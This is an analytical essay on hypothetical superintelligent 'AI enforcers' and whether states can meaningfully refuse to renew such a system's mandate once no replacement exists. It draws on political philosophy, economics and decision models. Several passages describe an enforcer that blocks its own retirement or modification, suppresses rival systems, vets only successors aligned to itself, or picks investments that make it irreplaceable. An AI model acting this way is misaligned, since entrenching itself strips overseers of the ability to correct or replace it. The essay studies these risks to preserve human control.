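# When an AI enforcer cannot be replaced: is renewing its mandate a real choice?

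## What is an AI enforcer, and why would its mandate expire?

An AI enforcer is an AI system with the power to uphold a short list of rules, such as bans on invading other countries or building dangerous AI. The idea comes from writers who expect AI to become far more capable than people, a level they usually call artificial superintelligence (ASI), and who doubt that governments could then keep the peace by themselves.

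No AI enforcer exists. The closest policy proposals are agreements that people would run, and none of them is in effect. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would stop dangerous AI research through legal bans and verification, but they concede that the political will for it is missing. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. That plan has no central enforcer either. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, according to the interview summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

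An AI enforcer's mandate consists of the task people give it, the powers they grant it for that task, and how long it may hold those powers. Several authors want to limit that time. A limit raises the questions of who decides what happens when the mandate expires and whether they could in practice do anything except renew it.

### The night watchman and the nanny

Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), described an enforcer in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). The name comes from political theory, where Robert Nozick popularised the "night-watchman state", a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft, keeps a monopoly on force and does little else. Neyman wants a superhuman AI to do this job among countries. It would stop invasions, genocides and large bioterror attacks, and leave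 ordinary murders to the police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the system would warn Russia that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead, the system would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

Neyman also gives the night watchman other duties. It would conduct surveillance, as unobtrusively as possible, and suppress rival superintelligences. It would also keep countries from claiming large parts of space too early, entrenching authoritarian rule with AI, and using extortion in negotiations. One reader replied that these additional duties would make the plan unworkable, because no major state would willingly give up its bargaining leverage or the option of invading as a last resort.

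Neyman says little about how the arrangement ends. He thinks the night watchman should prevent attempts to shut it down or change its aims, unless they follow procedures that its makers settled in advance. Retiring it should be possible but difficult, and should require a consensus of the world's major powers. Neyman is unsure how to write that condition, but he would not name the United States and China in it, since neither may be important a hundred years later. He sets no end date, though he regards the system as a transition. He leaves the choice of what comes next, perhaps a world government that countries join freely, to people with much better advice than anyone has now.

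The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a related system in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). The AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and it would control a huge number of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance. Its job is broader than an enforcer's because it would also help to abolish disease and scarcity. Strong inhibitions would keep it from altering its goals, quickly raising its own intelligence, or doing things that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew beforehand. It would also have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary.

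Goertzel's journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), describes an AI that would hold off the Singularity, meaning runaway change driven by superhuman AI, for 200 years. He calls it a nanny because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. But he gives nobody a vote on when it leaves. The deadline is one of the machine's own goals, and power then passes to another machine. If humanity learned after 20 years how to build a safe superintelligence, it would have to wait out the other 180, and Goertzel recommends patience. If the problems were still unsolved after 200 years, he suggests launching the nanny again. His whole answer to the possibility that somebody notices a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when nobody can undo the mistake, is "Oops." The article even allows for a nanny that holds off the Singularity "eternally".

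### Why build one, and why limit it

Neyman argues that the world would still be dangerous even if engineers mostly solved alignment. If many people had powerful AI, small groups could commit bioterrorism. If only a few governments or companies had it, countries that had fallen behind might do something drastic, even start a nuclear war, before an enemy gained a decisive lead. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, likewise argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI escapes control.

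Goertzel reasons from five premises. The first four are that nobody can practicably halt technological progress, that destruction keeps getting cheaper and easier, that people will be less and less able to monitor what others are building, and that an AI Nanny is much easier to make than a superintelligence that would predictably turn out well. The fifth, which Goertzel notes is a value judgment, is that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology would be undesirable. Only the fifth is a reason to end the nanny's mandate; the other four are reasons to build it.

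The main worry about all such plans is that a temporary power becomes permanent. A system able to stop every invasion could also stop many other things, including an attempt to remove it. One of Neyman's readers called a global entity with a monopoly on violence "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism" and feared that it might turn out corrupt, misaligned or permanent. Neyman thinks the risk of locking anything in is small because the night watchman's role is so limited. That is a fair answer to the fear that the system will decide how everyone lives, but a weaker answer to the fear of permanence, because a system with narrow duties can still be impossible to remove.

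Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses the dictators of the Roman Republic as the closest historical model for a time-limited mandate. In an extreme emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority, but for at most six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended the military crisis within sixteen days and resigned immediately. In Rost's account, the limit held because the dictator was not overwhelmingly more capable than everyone else, belonged to a society that expected him to step down, and faced consequences if he did not. Where those conditions weaken, emergency powers tend to expand and persist. An AI enforcer far more capable than its overseers would strain all three conditions at once.

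Proposals for advanced AI now often include some limit. Rost's definition of a "bounded superintelligent authority", which he evaluates without endorsing, requires people to reauthorise it periodically. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at every kind of task) might gain such an advantage that it became, in effect, a world government. The paper therefore tentatively favours an explicitly interim arrangement whose members must renegotiate it after some years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. It argues that people will design a better permanent arrangement once they have had longer to think and can use advanced AI to help them.

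### A ten-year enforcer and its two defaults

Suppose forty states agree to switch on an enforcer with two rules: no state may invade another, and nobody may build an AI system above an agreed level of danger. The mandate lasts ten years. At the start of the tenth year, the states meet to vote on whether to renew it for another ten. Each state has one vote, and renewal requires a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. If the motion fails, the enforcer stops work on the last day of its term. This example assumes that it does stop and does not try to stay in power.

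The forty states are the renewing body when they meet to decide whether to renew the mandate. The incumbent is the enforcer in office at that time. A replacement is any other AI system, or arrangement of people and machines, that could take over the incumbent's duties and perform them acceptably. If a working replacement is in place when the mandate ends, enforcement continues; otherwise there is a lapse.

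The default is what happens when the renewing body fails to reach a decision. An enforcer with an open-ended mandate like Neyman's continues until someone ends it, while a fixed-term mandate expires unless someone renews it. The choice of default can shift a lot of power.

Suppose the forty states had chosen an open-ended mandate and required 27 votes to end it. Any 14 states that liked the incumbent could then keep it in office indefinitely, against the wishes of the other 26. Under the ten-year term, renewal needs 27 votes, so 14 states that dislike the incumbent can end its mandate by withholding theirs. The difference is greater under Neyman's consensus rule, which would let one satisfied major power block the night watchman's retirement. If renewal needed a consensus instead, one dissatisfied major power could end the mandate. Under a simple majority, the default makes little difference,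 because it would take 21 votes to end an open-ended mandate and 20 refusals to end a fixed one.

Even then, a fixed term is useful because it requires the states to decide whether the enforcer should continue. An open-ended mandate can continue through neglect, since nobody has to put it on an agenda. A fixed term also gives the states bargaining power. Before granting ten more years, they can ask for fuller records of what the enforcer did, or for narrower powers, and say that they will otherwise let the mandate expire.

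A fixed date is an imprecise way to decide when a mandate should end, though. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares ways of ending a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI. A fixed term followed by a vote on extension scores well on precedent and on how easily everyone can tell when the term is over. It scores badly on accuracy, because the term ends whether or not the danger has passed. Finke also warns that interested parties can time their lobbying of governments to the approaching vote, and that developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months preparing to race ahead. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

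Real fixed terms have turned out very differently. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, ran for 25 years before its first renewal decision. A clause quoted in the United Nations conference record (1995) let a majority of the parties choose between extending the treaty for further fixed periods and extending it indefinitely. In the United Nations decision text, they decided that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely".

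American emergency powers show that a fixed term can also become a formality. The president declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and such emergencies need renewal every year. Forty-six years later, in *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2025), President Trump kept it in effect because relations had "not yet normalized". Trump (2026) then extended a second Iran emergency for another year. The parallel with an AI enforcer is loose, because the president renews his own powers, while the forty states would be renewing the enforcer's.

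Sometimes the default does take effect. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The parties used the extension, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months and say there was little agreement on what a new treaty might contain. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reported that there was still no replacement at the end of September and that a Kremlin spokesman expected negotiations to take a long time.

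So governments do let important agreements lapse. But New START only capped two arsenals. When it ended, each side could live without it, however nervously, because it still had its own weapons to deter the other. The forty states may have no such fallback. If they have relied on the enforcer for ten years, some will have let their own defences run down, and nobody else will be watching for dangerous AI projects.

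A fixed term gives the renewing body more power only if that body can tolerate what happens by default when it doesn't renew the mandate. Rost similarly argues that legal powers to override an AI authority are insufficient if people lack the practical capacity to use them. One of Neyman's readers applied the idea to bargaining, suggesting that the terms on which countries could negotiate their way out of the night watchman's rule might depend heavily on what would happen if they failed to agree.

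Suppose an AI enforcer's mandate comes up for a vote in year ten, after it has raised several false alarms and stopped one small invasion a week late. Thirty of the 40 delegations would like to be rid of it, and 14 refusals would be enough to end the mandate. But there is no replacement, and each delegation knows that without the enforcer, nothing would protect its country from a stronger neighbour the next morning. All 40 therefore vote to renew, as they would have if the enforcer had performed superbly.

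## When is a vote to renew a genuine choice?

The forty delegations broke no rule when they all voted to renew, and each could have voted no. Still, it seems odd to say that they chose the enforcer. The argument for calling their vote a formality runs as follows:

1. A vote to renew is a genuine choice only if refusal is an acceptable option.
2. When the incumbent is indispensable, refusal is not an acceptable option.
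3. Therefore a vote to renew an indispensable incumbent is not a genuine choice.

An incumbent is indispensable if no acceptable replacement exists and the expected harm from stopping enforcement is very high. Both conditions are necessary. Any country would suffer badly without a government, yet voters often dismiss governments because another party can take over within days. Given this definition, it is hard to deny that voters have no acceptable way to refuse an indispensable incumbent. Most of the dispute is about whether a genuine choice requires one.

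### Hume's passenger

In *Of the Original Contract*, David Hume attacked the theory that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. He argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he left, so his staying aboard doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority.

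The forty states are not quite in the position of the passenger who was carried aboard asleep, because they negotiated the enforcer's rules and agreed to switch it on. But they agreed to a ten-year term with a decision at the end, and consent to the first ten years is not consent to the next ten. If they have no workable alternative when the decision falls due, their original consent hardly helps. The difference from the passenger also shrinks with time. After a few renewals, most of the people voting will have had no part in the original agreement, so they will be in the passenger's position.

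Hume also imagined a usurper who rules for ten or a dozen years and keeps such good discipline among his troops that nobody rebels or even complains. The people's silence doesn't show that they consent. When the old prince returns with an army, they greet him with joy, which shows how reluctantly they had obeyed the usurper. Similarly, a 40–0 vote for an indispensable enforcer is weak evidence that the states are satisfied, because dissatisfied states would have voted the same way. Their votes would reveal their opinion of the enforcer only if they had an alternative.

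Hume thought people ought to obey even a government they had not consented to, because society could not otherwise survive, and that a promise to obey adds nothing to that reason. A defender of an indispensable enforcer could use this argument to say that if the world needs the enforcer, it does not matter whether the vote is genuine. However, Hume considered the duty to obey some government very strong, but the question of which government "more uncertain and dubious". Necessity shows at most that the forty states need an enforcer. It is a reason to keep this one, however it performs, only because there is no other. Hume quotes a Roman historian on Gordian, whom the soldiers made emperor because nobody else was available, and remarks that Gordian was a boy of fourteen.

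### How bad must the alternatives be?

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti gives the most useful modern account of choices like the passenger's. As Colburn describes her view in *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008), people act non-voluntarily when they act because they have no acceptable alternative. Acceptability depends on an objective standard, probably well-being. Otherwise, a man who considers champagne the only acceptable drink could say he had no choice but to drink it. Likewise, a delegation cannot claim to have no choice merely because it dislikes the country that built the replacement.

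Colburn counts an option as unacceptable only if it would harm the chooser so seriously that nobody could reasonably expect them to bear it. He adds that an option does not become unacceptable merely because another is much better. If the incumbent is superb and the replacement merely decent, refusing to renew would be foolish, but the states could bear the result.

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, offers a similar standard. According to *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra, 2016), Raz regards a person's options as inadequate if all but one would probably end the life the person has. This can include threats short of death. If someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers, the pianist's options are inadequate even though a satisfactory life without the piano is possible. By this standard, a lapse could make refusal unacceptable without killing millions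 of people. It would be enough that a country would probably lose its independence.

Having many options does not make a choice genuine if they are all trivial. Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food and water to stay alive, who can decide only small things. A renewing body could be in a similar position, free to choose the date of its meeting and the layout of the enforcer's annual report but not whether to renew the mandate for another ten years. Raz also applies autonomy to whole lives more than to single decisions. On that view, one forced renewal while engineers finish a replacement would be a much smaller loss than a forced renewal every ten years for a century.

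These philosophers write about individual people, but a body voting on renewal has no life of its own to lose. If the mandate lapsed, the harm would fall on the citizens the delegates represent. Colburn's standard can cover this case because it includes harm to people whose well-being the chooser treats as her own.

A harder case is a strong state that could defend itself after a lapse but votes to renew a bad enforcer only to protect its weaker neighbours. Colburn would call that vote voluntary, since a moral reason to avoid an option does not force anyone to avoid it. Olsaretti, in a reply to Colburn's article that shares its title, *The Concept of Voluntariness*, thinks the moral character of the options can matter too. Their disagreement does not affect whether a bad enforcer is removed, because the strong state votes for renewal either way.

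### Can states renew gladly without an alternative?

Suppose instead that the enforcer has been excellent, and the forty states renew its mandate because they are delighted with it. They have no replacement and could not withstand a lapse, but none of them is thinking about that when they vote. It would be strange to say that they acted against their will.

Olsaretti distinguishes staying voluntarily from being free to leave. In her first example, Daisy wants to leave a city surrounded by desert. Nobody prevents her from going, but she stays non-voluntarily, because she stays only to avoid dying on the way. In the second, Wendy lives contentedly in a city surrounded by a fence she could never cross. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because the fence is not her reason for staying. Locke had already described a similar case in *Of Power*, in which a man is carried, asleep,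 into a locked room with someone he longs to see. He wakes up and gladly stays. Locke says his stay is voluntary, though he is not at liberty to go.

A body can voluntarily renew an enforcer's mandate even when it could not have refused. So if "genuine" meant "voluntary", the argument for calling the vote a formality would fail.

Olsaretti asks when people are responsible for the bad consequences of their choices, but the argument needs a sense of "genuine" that fits the purpose of the vote. The states put an expiry date in the treaty so that they could get rid of a bad enforcer. Their willingness to renew a good one is no evidence that they could, because they would have renewed a bad one too, unhappily. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall describes someone who weighs several options, picks the best, and later learns that it was the only one available. The person decided as they would have with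 a real choice, but Wall thinks the decision lacked something significant, because autonomy also depends on what they could have done had they decided differently.

A renewal decision is therefore a genuine choice only if refusal is acceptable and poor performance would lead to it. By this standard, the delighted states did not have a genuine choice. This did them no harm this time because the enforcer performed well, but the vote would not have protected them if it had performed badly.

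Whether a choice is voluntary also depends on what the chooser believes. Colburn imagines two bank managers, Hilda and Grace, whom the same robber threatens on different occasions. Hilda opens the safe because she thinks the gun is loaded. It is empty, so she could safely have refused, but she still acted non-voluntarily. Grace thinks the gun is empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. She acted voluntarily, even though the gun was loaded this time and refusing would have killed her.

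The forty states could be wrong about the replacement in either direction. If they wrongly believe that it would fail, they will keep a poor incumbent just as they would if there were no replacement. If they wrongly believe that it would work, they will vote with complete freedom and bring about a lapse. The states may also deserve blame for their position, perhaps because they ignored the replacement project in year three, when there was still time to test it. Colburn treats that kind of earlier failure as separate from whether the later choice was voluntary, and blaming the states does not give them another option in year ten.

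### Necessity is not coercion

An enforcer can be indispensable without having threatened anyone. Kiener's *Coercion* notes that almost all theorists think only a person or group, not circumstances alone, can coerce someone. Robert Nozick's influential definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises, requires one party to aim to stop another from doing something and to make a credible claim that doing it will have worse consequences. An enforcer that does its job, answers questions and stops when its mandate ends meets none of these conditions.

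English judges have had to decide whether dependence alone amounts to illegitimate pressure. Times Travel, a small agency, sold almost nothing but tickets for flights to and from Pakistan. According to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021), only one airline operated those flights. In 2012 the airline lawfully terminated its agency contracts and offered Times Travel a new one that required it to give up its claims to unpaid commission. The agency could hardly have survived a refusal, so it signed, and later sued. The High Court found economic duress, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. The UK Supreme Court sided with the airline in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation (Respondent) v Times Travel (UK) Ltd (Appellant)* (2021) and let the contract stand.

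Necessity can confine a chooser as much as coercion does. Wall imagines a stranger who tells you that your car will probably be damaged if you park in a certain place. You take this for a threat, then learn that it was a friendly warning about construction work overhead. You have no more reason to park there than before. Olsaretti similarly holds that a robber's victim and a worker who must take any job or face severe hardship both lack an acceptable alternative. In Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, a critic objects that her account allows people to be forced without anyone forcing them. Although that use of "forced" is awkward, it accurately describes the position of the forty states.

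The distinction between coercion and the lack of an alternative matters most for the remedy. Better behaviour by the enforcer would end coercion, but it would not enable the states to refuse renewal if they have nothing to replace the enforcer with.

Zimmerman's account of coercion, as Kiener reports it, makes the line less clear. On this view, an offer can be coercive if the person making it actively keeps the other party from something better, for instance by offering a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking elsewhere. Neyman's night watchman would suppress rival superintelligences, one of which might have replaced it. The states would have told it to do this, so "coercion" still seems the wrong word, but the watchman would be helping to create the lack of alternatives that keeps it in office.

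### Formal and usable authority

None of this affects the states' legal position. Locke held that a man whose chains are off and whose prison door is open is "perfectly at liberty", even if he stays because the night is dark or he has no other lodging. In that sense, the states are at liberty to let the mandate expire. Fear does not necessarily invalidate a renewal either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Hobbes thought that promises extracted by fear were valid.

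The states have formal authority because they have the right to refuse renewal. That authority is usable only if they could refuse when the enforcer performs badly and live with the consequences. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a similar distinction to discuss permanent disempowerment. It argues that people can delegate a great deal to AI without permanently losing control, as long as they keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The danger comes when these no longer give people a realistic way to regain control.

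States can lose usable authority while keeping the same formal authority. Suppose two companies each have a suitable enforcer in year one, and the states appoint one of them. By year ten, the other company has closed. The incumbent has not resisted anyone or exceeded its powers, and it would still stop if it lost the vote. But the states can no longer appoint the other enforcer instead, even though the treaty and its voting rule are the same.

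### How badly could the incumbent perform before being dismissed?

A practical test of whether the renewing body has usable authority is how badly the incumbent would have to perform before the body dismissed it. The vote is a real safeguard if a moderately poor record would be enough, but close to a formality if only a catastrophe would.

We can illustrate the test with invented figures. We score the states' next ten years on a scale where 0 is how well off they were before they had an enforcer. A good incumbent is worth 100 and a working replacement 95, and moving from one to the other subtracts 10. A lapse is worth −1,000, far worse than never having had an enforcer, because the states' own defences have run down. The same reasoning works for any other figures.

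The states should renew the mandate if

V ≥ max(R − S, L)

where V is the value of the incumbent, R the value of the replacement, S the switching cost and L the value of a lapse. In words, they should keep the incumbent if it is at least as good as the better of two alternatives: switching to the replacement, or having no enforcer at all.

With a proven replacement, switching is worth 95 − 10 = 85, so the states dismiss any incumbent worth less than 85. Suppose the false alarms and the late response to an invasion have reduced the incumbent's value to 60. The states would gain 25 by replacing it. Without a replacement, their only alternative is to let the mandate lapse, which is worth −1,000, so they keep the incumbent whether it is worth 60, 0 or −900. Even at −900, they would be right to renew its mandate, although they would be far better off if they had never built it.

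Given their options, the delegates are therefore making the correct decision each time they renew, not a cowardly or irrational one. But renewal would be correct for almost any incumbent, so the prospect of a vote gives nobody a reason to keep the enforcer's performance high.

Real decision-makers may tolerate even more than the formula implies. *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) models company boards that gradually learn how able their chief executive is and decide whether to fire them. The model matches the low rate of actual firings only if the average board behaves as if replacing a chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of this to entrenchment, the protection that sitting executives enjoy, and little to any real cost to shareholders. Without the perceived cost, shareholder value in the model would rise by 3 percent. Taylor inferred the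 cost from firing rates, and company boards are not voting on an AI enforcer's mandate. But if delegates treated a switching cost of 10 as though it were 30, they would dismiss only incumbents worth less than 65, even if a proven replacement were available.

The formula also treats the forty states as a single chooser, although each would value a lapse differently. A state with a strong army might value a lapse at −50 and be willing to refuse an incumbent that its neighbours would keep on almost any terms. If 14 states are in that position, they can end the mandate for everyone, which gives them a good deal of bargaining power over the rest.

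### Why an unproven replacement barely helps

Most replacements would fall somewhere between proven and non-existent. Suppose a new system works with probability p, and that otherwise the result is a lapse. Dismissing the incumbent then has an expected value of

85p − 1,000(1 − p) = 1,085p − 1,000

If the incumbent is worth 60, replacing it has a higher expected value than renewing it only if p, the probability that the replacement works, is greater than 1,060 ÷ 1,085, or about 97.7 percent. The threshold is this high because, compared with renewal, the states would gain only 25 if the replacement worked but lose 1,060 if it failed.

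The same calculation gives the dismissal point for other levels of confidence:

| Chance that the replacement works | The states dismiss an incumbent worth less than |
|---|---|
| 0% | −1,000 |
| 50% | −458 |
| 80% | −132 |
| 90% | −24 |
| 95% | 31 |
| 99% | 74 |
| 100% | 85 |

A replacement with an even chance of working raises the dismissal point from −1,000 to −458, but every incumbent in that range is a disaster. Until the chance of success passes about 92 percent, the states would keep some enforcers that leave them worse off than they were before they had one. An unproven replacement can therefore offer some protection against a terrible incumbent but almost none against a mediocre one, which a renewing body will probably face more often.

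These figures apply only if delegates care solely about the average outcome. A delegate who expected to take the blame for a catastrophic lapse, but little blame for ten more years of false alarms, would demand better odds than 97.7 percent. The figures also apply only if a failed replacement always means a full lapse. If the states could quickly bring the incumbent back, failure would do less harm and they could accept a riskier replacement.

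Whether the states can dismiss the incumbent depends on how bad a lapse would be, as well as on their confidence in the replacement, which practice might raise. If a lapse were worth −100 instead of −1,000, they could dismiss the incumbent worth 60 once the replacement had about an 86.5 percent chance of working, even though the replacement itself would be no better than before.

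## How does an enforcer become irreplaceable?

An enforcer can start out replaceable. In year one of the ten-year example, two companies each had a suitable system. We also assume that most of the forty states had armies that could hold off a neighbour for a while. By year ten, the states had only one enforcer and could not manage without it. Five processes could cause this change, and several could happen at once.

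A ban on rival AI, specialised investments and deliberate entrenchment all remove possible replacements for the enforcer. Disarmament doesn't affect the replacements but makes a lapse in the mandate more harmful. The loss of human skill both removes replacements and makes a lapse more harmful. A state that rebuilds its army can therefore better survive a lapse, but it still has no other enforcer to appoint.

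### An enforcer that bans its own successors

The forty states' second rule is that nobody may build an AI system above an agreed level of danger. The enforcer must be well above that level, because it has to be able to defeat anyone who breaks the rules, including a major power with advanced AI of its own. Any system that could take over from it must be well above that level too. A company that set out to build a replacement would therefore be breaking the rule, and the enforcer would have to stop it. The better the enforcer does its job, the fewer possible replacements there will be in year ten, even if everyone involved has good intentions.

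In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman would have the system either prevent training runs that might produce competing superintelligences or audit those superintelligences to make sure they would not do anything it would want to prevent. Neyman wants it to stop comparably powerful systems "that aren't aligned to it", so when auditing, the incumbent would vet its own possible successors and pass the ones that shared its aims. Such a successor could take over if the incumbent broke down, but it would be little use to states that had come to distrust the incumbent's aims.

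Neyman doesn't think this would permanently cap other AI, because the night watchman would keep improving itself and could then safely let others build more capable systems. Suppose the enforcer starts at 100 on some scale of capability and lets others build up to 60. Ten years later it has reached 1,000 and allows 600. Everyone else's AI is now far more capable than the enforcer originally was, but the enforcer's relative lead hasn't changed.

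A successor at 600, the general limit, could not reliably stop systems as capable as itself, and it could face many of them because everyone may build up to that limit. This would be true even if the incumbent stopped at the end of its term and left no opponent above 600. The successor doesn't have to match the incumbent, but it has to be stronger than the rule-breakers, so it would need to be clearly above the limit, perhaps at 800, before the incumbent left. The states would have to write that exception into the mandate, because otherwise the enforcer would be right to prevent anyone from building its successor.

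### From many bidders to one

Economists have studied a similar problem in services such as water, gas and cable television. One company can often serve a town more cheaply than two, because a second set of pipes or cables would be wasteful. The conventional remedy for such a natural monopoly was for a public body to regulate its prices. Harold Demsetz argued in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968) that a single supplier could still face competition. A town could invite companies to bid for the franchise, the exclusive right to serve it, and choose the one that offered the lowest price. With enough bidders, the price would fall to a competitive level. Crocker and Masten note in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (1996) that Edwin Chadwick had recommended "competition for the field" as early as 1859.

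Deciding every ten years whether to renew an enforcer's mandate resembles holding a Demsetz auction each time. Only one enforcer can hold office at once, but several could compete for the position, and the prospect of the next competition should keep the winner performing well.

Oliver Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, replied that such bidding has much more serious problems than its supporters had recognised. One is that the second auction would be very different from the first, because of what he calls the "fundamental transformation". At first, many companies bid on roughly equal terms. The winner then invests in things that are valuable mainly for this customer, such as cables under this town's streets, and its staff learn the job by doing it. When the franchise comes up for renewal, a challenger has to duplicate the incumbent's equipment or buy it, and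 then learn what the incumbent's staff already know. Williamson explains in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), that this is how bidding among many companies can turn into an exchange between very few.

After ten years, an enforcer might have specialised sensors and robots in forty countries, all connected to equipment that nobody else has operated. On the scale used earlier, a switching cost of 10 meant the states would dismiss any incumbent worth less than 85. If ten years of investment raised that cost to 60, they would dismiss only an incumbent worth less than 35.

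Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, argues that the transformation requires three conditions. The assets must be specialised, people must be unable to foresee and write down everything that might happen, and at least some of them must be opportunistic, meaning willing to mislead or exploit a partner when they would benefit. Without opportunism, the parties would keep a promise to disclose everything relevant and cooperate at renewal.

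A reliably honest enforcer might meet that standard better than any cable company. It would give a challenger its records and hand over the sensors without haggling. But the challenger would still have to learn the job, and some of what the incumbent had learned might be hard to pass on. The states would also have to trust that the enforcer was honest, even though one purpose of a renewal vote is to let them act on doubts about its honesty.

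Williamson's main example was Oakland, California, which invited bids in 1970 to build and run a cable television system. The franchise would go to the company that offered the lowest monthly fee for basic service. The 15-year contract let the city terminate it if the company missed its deadlines. According to Crocker and Masten, the simple criterion led to misleading bids, and the city and the company then argued over price, quality and timing. The city had the formal right to acquire the system and transfer it to another operator, but was unable or unwilling to use it, so it could only regulate the company or put up with a monopoly.

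Williamson recognised that one city might not be representative, and the later studies that Crocker and Masten review are more favourable to franchise bidding. Mark Zupan found that only 7 of 3,516 American cable communities, or about one in 500, had failed to renew with the incumbent. He also compared 59 renewed franchises with 66 new ones from the same period and found significant differences on only two of six terms, the number of channels and the price of the leading pay service. Incumbents therefore don't seem to have exploited their apparent entrenchment very much. Robin Prager surveyed 221 communities and found that most were satisfied, although more than a fifth reported problems such as major disputes, construction delays or poor quality.

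Zupan attributes the cable companies' restraint to their reputations, penalty clauses, the cities' bargaining power and the threat that a city would run the service itself. The cable studies show that an incumbent can behave well even when it is almost never replaced, but most of these constraints would be weaker against an AI enforcer. A cable company that treats one town badly may lose bids elsewhere, while a global enforcer has no other customers to lose. The states would struggle to penalize a system more powerful than any of them, and they could hardly threaten to do the job themselves if they no longer had the means. They would also have less bargaining power than a town, which can live without cable television for a year.

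*Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* reports a clearer success. London Underground invited bids for a thirty-year contract to operate, maintain and renew its power network, and did not encounter Oakland's problems. But this is evidence about the first auction, and Williamson's argument is mainly about the second, which would not take place until the thirty years were up.

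Buyers can also prevent some of the dependence. Williamson notes that they can redesign a product to require fewer specialised assets, though it then performs somewhat worse. The forty states could own the sensors and robots and require standard connections, so that a different enforcer could use the same equipment. Enforcement might then be slower.

### Investments that only the incumbent can run

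An incumbent could also deliberately make itself hard to replace. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in *Management Entrenchment* (1989), model company managers who choose investments that are worth more under their own management than under anyone else's, even when other investments would be better for shareholders. Replacing these managers then becomes expensive, so their jobs are safer and they can obtain higher pay and more freedom to set company strategy.

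Suppose an enforcer has to choose between two sensor networks. The first would add 10 to the value of any system that used it. The second would add only 6, and only for the incumbent, because no other system could interpret its data. The first is clearly better for the states:

| Network | Value of the incumbent | Value of switching to the replacement | How much the incumbent could deteriorate before dismissal |
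|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| Usable by any enforcer | 110 | 95 | 15 |
| Usable only by the incumbent | 106 | 85 | 21 |

An incumbent that wanted to stay in office would choose the second network, because the states would then tolerate a larger decline in its performance.

Shleifer and Vishny's managers want to keep their jobs. An enforcer might not, but the company that built it might well want to keep the contract. The enforcer could also choose the second network for an innocent reason, such as faster warnings, and the states would have trouble telling which reason was behind the choice. The risk is greater if the incumbent makes its own investment decisions. Neyman thinks it might be reasonable to let the night watchman take part in the world economy to gain resources for improving itself, which would give it many such decisions. The states could reserve the largest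 decisions for themselves and ask each time how much the investment would be worth under a different enforcer.

Shleifer and Vishny offer a theory, and it is hard to say how common this behaviour is. Taylor found that boards act as if dismissing a chief executive were very costly. This is consistent with the theory, but it would also fit other kinds of entrenchment, such as a board full of the executive's friends.

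### Skills that people stop practising

For some duties, an organisation of inspectors, analysts and peacekeepers using ordinary machines could replace the enforcer, so the states wouldn't need another superhuman system. If those people lose their skills, the states lose a possible replacement and will cope worse if the mandate lapses.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how this might happen in companies. AI produces plausible work, so managers conclude that it has replaced the human ability behind the work. They hire fewer people, and fewer beginners learn the job. The damage may become obvious only when something breaks and nobody understands it well enough to fix it. Rohde draws mainly on studies of software development and presents no new data. A government might similarly close its school for weapons inspectors in year four because the enforcer's reports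 are so much better than the inspectors'.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turn a similar idea into a mathematical model. H is people's skill and D is the share of the work they delegate to AI, both on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the AI's capability, where 1 represents human experts. The model has two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

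In the first equation, people gain skill from the work they still do themselves, at a rate set by α, and lose it as they delegate, at a rate set by β. People with almost no skill learn very slowly, and without the small number ε they could not start learning again. In the second equation, delegation grows when the AI is better than people, with strength γ, and grows faster when others are delegating too, with strength δ.

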